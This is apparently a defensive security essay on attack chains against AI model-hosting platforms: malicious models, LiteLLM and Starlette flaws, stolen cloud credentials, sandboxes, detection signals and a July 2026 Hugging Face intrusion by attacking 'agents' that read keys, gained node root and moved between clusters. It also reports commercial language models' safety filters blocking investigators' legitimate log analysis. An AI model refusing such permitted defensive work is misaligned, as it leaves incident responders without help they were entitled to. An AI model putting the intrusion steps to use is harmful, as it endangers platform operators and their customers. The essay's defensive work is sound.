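LiteLLM is a real example. CVE-2026-42271, a flaw disclosed in April 2026, let a user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine. Open Source For You gives its score as 8.7. In May, researchers disclosed a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* explains that Starlette rebuilt each request's address partly from text the sender controls. A security check could therefore examine one address while the server acted on another.

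Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) reports that the Starlette flaw let an attacker use the LiteLLM flaw without a key. The company scored the pair at 10.0. The two scores may come from different versions of CVSS, so the gap between them is only approximate, but the set of possible attackers clearly grew. An operator who read the LiteLLM notice in April would have believed that outsiders needed a key, which was no longer true by June. Microsoft considers the initial access in its LiteLLM case consistent with this combination.

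Combining scores works less well for a chain from a malicious model to cloud permissions, because many of its links aren't software flaws. A role with too many permissions in one company's account normally has no CVE number or published score. FIRST also warns that the CVSS base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to judge risk. To judge the risk of such a chain, the operator has to find out which credentials the machine can get and what they give access to, for instance by drawing a graph of the permissions.

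### An illustrative calculation

The same problem arises when someone estimates the chance that a whole chain succeeds. Suppose an attacker needs three things to happen: the platform runs a malicious model, the model's pod gets its node's credentials, and those credentials give access to other customers' models. In this invented example, a reviewer puts the chances at 10%, 20% and 20%. Multiplying them gives 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.4%, or one attempt in 250.

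This is correct only if the second figure is the chance of getting the credentials *once the model is running*, and the third is the chance of opening the models *once the attacker has the credentials*. A reviewer who takes the 20% figures from surveys of many companies has answered a different question. Suppose this platform builds all its nodes from one template that leaves the metadata service open and gives every node a role that can read every customer's models. Once the malicious model runs, the later links almost always hold:

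| Link | Reviewer's estimate | With the shared template |
|---|---|---|
| The platform runs a malicious model | 10% | 10% |
| Its pod gets the node's credentials | 20% | 95% |
| The credentials open other customers' models | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 0.4% | 9.0% |

The chance is now more than 22 times the reviewer's estimate, and nearly all the protection comes from keeping the malicious model out. That protection is weaker if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

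If the reviewer doesn't know which template the platform uses, only that a fifth of platforms use the open one and that the chain always fails on the others, the overall chance is 0.20 × 9.0%, or about 1.8%. This is still more than four times 0.4%, even though about a fifth of pods can get their node's credentials in both calculations. The results differ because the two errors occur together, so a platform that doesn't stop the attack at the second link will almost certainly not stop it at the third.

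The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports a survey that found a shared default of this kind. Of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet, 294 (9.6%) accepted the same example key. Each gateway either accepts the key every time or never does, so 9.6% is not an attacker's chance of success on each attempt at a particular gateway.

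### Does the model file matter?

Some of the evidence suggests that the model file is incidental. At Replicate and SAP AI Core, Wiz could submit its own code as an ordinary customer, so safer file formats would not have helped. The attacks on MLflow and the gateways used no model, yet some of them ended with the same kinds of stolen credentials. On this view, the main failure is that code running in one place could reach resources it didn't need, and work on pickle or scanners distracts from fixing that.

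The argument is strong for a provider that sells computing to the public, but weaker when the victim doesn't intend to run a stranger's code. In ModeLeak's second attack and in Pickle in the Middle, a company unknowingly deploys the attacker's model. The attacker has no right to submit a job in the victim's project, so without the malicious model they would need another way in before they could use the project's permissions.

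People do run the wrong model by mistake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI model. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed information-stealing malware on Windows machines. The repository was among the most popular on the site and had more than 200,000 recorded downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The count doesn't show how many people ran the script, and the malware was better suited to personal computers than to model servers. But advice to treat a stranger's model as a stranger's code would not have warned these users, because they thought they were getting OpenAI's model.

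An attacker can deceive users with a software package in the same way. In October 2026, an attacker published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials, and it stayed available for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within roughly four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. A company that checked every model but installed this package would have had much the same problem.

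Even a platform built to run customers' code may contain some kinds of file better than others. In 2024, Hugging Face isolated the startup commands of Spaces applications well, but a model on its inference service could get the credentials of the node it ran on. The company had apparently protected itself better against uploads that were openly programs than against models, which could run the same code.

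## Isolating models, limiting credentials and detecting intrusions

A provider that runs strangers' models should expect a malicious one to get past its scanners. The harm then depends on how well the model's code is isolated, which credentials and connections it can use, and how soon someone notices.

### Containers, substitute kernels and small virtual machines

Ordinary containers share their node's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose all the tenants on a server, as *Aquifer* (2026) points out.

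gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. When code in the container asks to open a file or start a process, gVisor intercepts the request and handles it in an ordinary program, so hostile code has much less direct contact with the node's kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates this as weaker than a virtual machine because gVisor still relies on the node's operating system. Some programs also fail under gVisor because it doesn't support every request they make.

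A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the program that runs the machine. Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines, and AWS built Firecracker to run microVMs. AWS uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, and the commercial sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use microVMs, according to *SideKernel* (2026). However, *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which data leaked between Firecracker machines through the processor they shared. A provider worried about such leaks would have to give each tenant separate hardware.

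Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) compares start-up times, but its publisher, Edera, sells a competing product. *AI Code Sandboxes* does not accept Edera's performance figures as authoritative.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the node | A substitute on top of the node's | Its own |
| Start-up time in Edera's test | 0.57 seconds | 0.68 seconds | 1.9 seconds (Kata), 2.4 seconds (Firecracker) |
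| Graphics processors | Yes | Yes, with supported NVIDIA drivers | Not with Firecracker |

*Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Edera's figure is probably higher because it includes starting a container inside the virtual machine. Either delay is trivial for a model server that loads gigabytes of weights and then runs for days, but it could matter for short jobs such as generating dataset previews.

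Isolation can also slow a program while it runs. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) reports that Kata had the lowest throughput at almost every file size in a web server test. gVisor may slow models less, because most of their work happens on the graphics processor and needs few requests to the kernel, according to gVisor (2023).

### Isolation on graphics processors

Firecracker leaves out support for graphics processors to save memory and start faster, as *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains. It therefore suits small models and file processing better than large language models. Fuller virtual machines can access a physical graphics processor directly. *MaLV-OS* (2025) measured an average overhead of 13% for direct access on standard training tasks, and more for recent models on faster processors. The overhead may be higher or lower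 when serving a model.

Direct access also ties a whole processor to one virtual machine, so small tenants can't share it as they could with containers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses Firecracker for security-sensitive tasks but runs short graphics-processor jobs in containers, several of which can share one processor.

gVisor avoids most of the cost by passing a program's commands to NVIDIA's driver with little interference. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes the effect on performance as negligible for work that mainly uses the graphics processor. But this leaves the driver within reach of hostile code, so a flaw there could still let an attacker out. gVisor also has to know the command layout of each driver version, which NVIDIA can change at any release, so an operator may have to wait before installing a new driver. gVisor's *TPU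 Support* lists similar support for Google's own AI processors, from version 4 to TPU7x.

gVisor looks like the easier way to improve isolation in a shared inference service. A virtual machine with its own graphics processor looks stronger but more expensive. Neither stops code from using a credential that its container can request over the network.

### Credentials that expire or stay outside the container

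Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) divides the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face into twelve steps and describes ten as reading credentials and two as creating new tokens from them. The count is loose, since the ten include running code and logging in to a database. Delinea also sells software for managing credentials. Its rule for estimating damage is still useful. If a bug lets an attacker read any file in a container, the damage includes at least everything the credentials stored there give access to.

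Making credentials expire quickly can reduce this harm. A program called a vault keeps the permanent credential and issues temporary ones. Delinea's vault can issue AWS credentials that last 15 minutes, the shortest period AWS allows. This helps when a thief copies a credential and can't return for another, but an automated attacker can do a lot in 15 minutes. Short-lived credentials therefore also need narrow permissions.

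A credential-injecting proxy takes each request from the model server, adds the credential and forwards the request. Hostile code in the server can't copy the credential because it never receives it, but it can still send requests through the proxy while it is running. The proxy therefore has to limit which requests it accepts, for example by allowing a model server to read only one folder.

The same limit applies to signing keys. AWS can hold a signing key in a service that signs messages without releasing the key. trackr.live warns that a compromised program with unrestricted permission to use this service can still get valid signatures on forged tokens. It recommends having a small separate program request each signature after checking whom the token identifies, where it will work and how long it will last. Encrypting the stored key would not have helped Hugging Face, because Kubernetes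 decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it.

### Tailscale's account of its part

The agents joined Hugging Face's private network without exploiting a flaw in Tailscale's software, but Tailscale wrote that "we should have been able to prevent it anyway." It also noted that the agents had taken over a node and read 136 keys before they used its product.

Tailscale argues that a credential-injecting proxy it sells would have kept those keys from the agents if fully deployed. This would be true only if Hugging Face had moved every one of the keys behind the proxy. Tailscale had bought the product a few months earlier and admits that most of its customers hadn't looked at it yet.

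Tailscale's admissions about what goes wrong in practice are better evidence, because they don't help it sell anything. Vaults that issue temporary credentials take a lot of work to set up and maintain, so many companies don't use them. Tailscale can tie a machine's identity to a security chip so that nobody can copy it, but the company had to turn this off by default on Linux and Windows because of problems with some users' hardware.

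Tailscale also says the reusable key was unnecessary. With workload identity federation, a machine joins the network by presenting a short-lived proof of identity from its own cloud platform, so there is no permanent key to store. *Hugging Face Breach*, by Tailscale's competitor NetFoundry, likewise blames a reusable key that never expired and recommends single-use enrolment. Both companies have something to sell, but Hugging Face's own repairs support them on this point. According to Delinea, Hugging Face moved its remaining workloads to this kind of identity.

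### Separate credentials for clusters and models

Giving each cluster its own administrator credential limits how far an attacker can go and makes the damage easier to assess afterwards. When several clusters share a credential, investigators can't tell from the logs which cluster's copy an attacker used. Hugging Face replaced credentials even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Delinea attributes much of this work to shared, permanent credentials, which left Hugging Face unable to prove what the agents hadn't reached.

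Google recommends that customers use their own service accounts for AI agents on Vertex AI. On a managed platform, such an account helps only if it has fewer permissions than the default one. A company with ten models would get the most protection from ten accounts, each able to read only one model's files, but it would have to maintain ten sets of permissions. Many companies will probably settle for one account per team, which lets a malicious model read that team's other models.

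### Filtering outbound traffic

A model server has to receive requests and return answers, but it often has no reason to open connections of its own. An operator can block all outbound traffic except to the few destinations the server needs. This would have stopped the remote command line in ModeLeak and kept the token stolen in Pickle in the Middle from leaving the container.

Restricting outbound traffic would not have stopped Wiz's altered gpt2, which communicated through ordinary prompts and answers. Filtering by site name would also have failed in July 2026, because the agents' traffic went to Hugging Face's own site, and such a filter can't distinguish an attacker's dataset from anyone else's. A stricter design would have a trusted program download the model first, then load it in a pod with no outbound access.

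Operators also need rules for internal traffic, like the one that kept the agents out of the main Hub database. Such rules fail if a customer's job can take on an identity that is exempt from them, as one could at SAP.

### Authenticated registries

A container registry needs to identify the customer making each request and restrict that customer to their own images. For Hugging Face's Spaces, a password shared by every build job would not have been enough. A safer design gives each build a temporary credential that can write only that build's image.

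This still doesn't protect a company whose own publishing system has been compromised. Sharma and Sedai describe incidents in which an attacker altered a model on its way to deployment and published it under the same label, signed with a legitimate credential. The deployment system then promoted the altered model through its normal stages. A registry would have accepted it too, because the login and signature were valid.

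### Admission control

Admission control checks each new pod after Kubernetes has confirmed that the requester may create one. A rule against pods with full rights over their node would have blocked the method the agents used to gain root at Hugging Face, even if the storage program had kept its excessive permission.

The rule needs exceptions because some storage and monitoring programs require these rights. An attacker who can create pods under an exception can bypass the rule, and an attacker who already administers the cluster can turn it off. Elastic recommends denying pods that request these rights by default, so that operators have to approve each exception.

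Upgrading Kubernetes would probably not have had the same effect. Version 1.33 introduced a default limit on the tokens a node can request, but it restricts where a token will be accepted, not which service account the token represents. trackr.live concludes that the limit would very likely have allowed the agents' request for the storage program's token.

### Events that reveal each link

An attack chain leaves traces in several logs, but most of the events also have innocent explanations. The table lists signals from Elastic, trackr.live, and Sharma and Sedai alongside ordinary reasons for them.

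| Link in the chain | Event to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious file runs code | A model server or dataset worker starts a shell or a download program | The server installs packages when it starts |
| The code looks for credentials | A process contacts the metadata service or reads the pod's token | Normal cloud software does the same |
| A pod acts as its node | A node requests a token for a pod it isn't running | The list of running pods is out of date |
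| The attacker takes over a node | Someone creates a pod with full rights or access to the node's disk | An administrator installs storage software |
| A credential leaves the cloud | A machine's role makes requests from an outside address | An administrator is testing from elsewhere |
| The attacker enters other clusters | One identity reads many secrets in a short time | A deployment program is updating applications |

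A shell started by a model server is one of the more useful signs of an intrusion, since few servers need one while answering requests. But code in a malicious model can run inside the Python process that loaded it, without starting another program. Elastic doesn't claim that its rules would catch custom tools built to avoid them.

### Why stolen workload credentials look routine

A login system can require a second proof of identity from someone using a stolen password, but a program usually has only its credential, so anyone who holds that credential can make the same requests. Sharma and Sedai found that hostile code and normal applications contacted Azure's metadata service at the same address and with the same headers. Installing a malicious package also looked like the thousands of harmless installations that happen every day in large machine learning clusters, which security teams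 have learned to ignore.

An alert on every token request would produce too many false alarms to be useful. If a cluster has 300 pods and each pod's token lasts an hour, the nodes must request at least 7,200 tokens a day. trackr.live recommends comparing each request with a list of the pods on that node and raising an alert only if the node requests a token for a pod it isn't running. The list has to stay current, and trackr.live warns that these lists often stop updating without anyone noticing.

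The address a request comes from can be a stronger clue. According to Delinea, credentials that Amazon had issued to one of Hugging Face's nodes were used from two outside hosting companies in July 2026. Amazon's GuardDuty monitoring service has alerts for this kind of use. Hugging Face has since committed to flagging tokens used from unexpected places and enforcing tighter limits on where requests can come from. An enforced limit is better than an alert because it works even if nobody is watching. Neither measure helps against code that uses the credential from inside the original pod.

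Defenders sometimes have to look at the order of events to detect an intrusion. It may be normal for a model server to read its own files all day, but a request to list its permissions followed by many secret reads in quick succession is hard to explain. The operator needs logs that record both. On Amazon's EKS, the Kubernetes control-plane logs are off by default and cost extra. One records logins and another records what each identity then did, so an operator who pays only for the login records would have no record of the secrets the attacker read.

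### How quickly defenders have to respond

The 86-second theft on AKS was too fast for a person to intervene. The agents at Hugging Face took hours to reach other clusters, so a prompt response to the warning that staff missed could have limited the damage. In its disclosure, Hugging Face said a serious warning would now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Its investigators wanted to use commercial language models to analyse the logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

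### The documented cases against the controls

The table shows which controls would probably have interrupted each attack, and between which points. Nobody has repeated the attacks with these controls in place, so the entries are inferences from the published steps.

| Case | Separate kernel or virtual machine | Narrower credentials or blocked metadata service | Other network rules | Registry or admission rules |
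|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inference, 2024 | No | Yes, from pod to node | No | No |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes, from build job to other customers' images |
| Replicate, 2024 | Only with a separate network | No | Yes, from container to request queue | No |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | No | Partly, from cluster to customers' cloud accounts | The existing rules failed | Yes, from job to proxy's identity |
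| ModeLeak's malicious model, 2024 | No | Yes, from container to other models | Partly, at the remote command line | Yes, if only approved images could run |
| Pickle in the Middle, 2026 | No | Yes, from container to other models | Partly, when the token left | No |
| SageMaker's default role | No | Yes, from model to Glue's scripts | No | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No | Yes, from pod to node and between clusters | Partly, when stolen keys were used from outside | Yes, from storage program to root on a node |

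Better credentials would have interrupted five of the eight attacks, while a separate kernel alone would have interrupted none. Providers still need sandboxes. Attackers take the easiest route, and in these cases they could get what they wanted without a kernel flaw. If a provider fixes its credentials but leaves every tenant on one kernel, attackers will target that kernel next. Attacks that a sandbox stopped are also less likely to be published.

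Blocking one step of an attack also doesn't undo harm from earlier steps. In Pickle in the Middle, the attacker had the company's model before running any code. Delinea considers blocking the metadata service the most useful single fix for the July 2026 intrusion, and Hugging Face has done this for all workloads. But the agents would still have reached some private data, because they had already read passwords from the worker's environment, including one that opened an internal database.

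### What only the provider can repair

On a shared inference service, customers can't choose the node's role, block the metadata service, secure the provider's registry or decide whose model runs beside theirs. Their main protection is to avoid storing valuable credentials with the service and, after an incident, to replace any they did store, as Hugging Face asked its users to do in July.

On a managed platform such as Vertex AI or SageMaker, only the provider can change the default permissions for new customers, fix its own libraries and protect the images that all customers run. Google also sets the scopes of the AI agents' tokens, and customers couldn't edit those scopes when Unit 42 examined them. Customers can choose a narrower service account, update the provider's library wherever they use it, and put especially sensitive models in a separate project. They also have to check roles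 created before a fix, because existing roles didn't change when AWS narrowed its default for SageMaker.

Organisations that run their own model servers have to do nearly all of this themselves. Microsoft scans models for malicious code in Azure AI Foundry, but a company that deploys its own models on AKS doesn't automatically get that protection. Sharma and Sedai found that almost every production system they analysed loaded model files without scanning them. But these operators control the whole chain, so they can block the metadata service, remove unneeded credentials and reject privileged pods without waiting for a provider.
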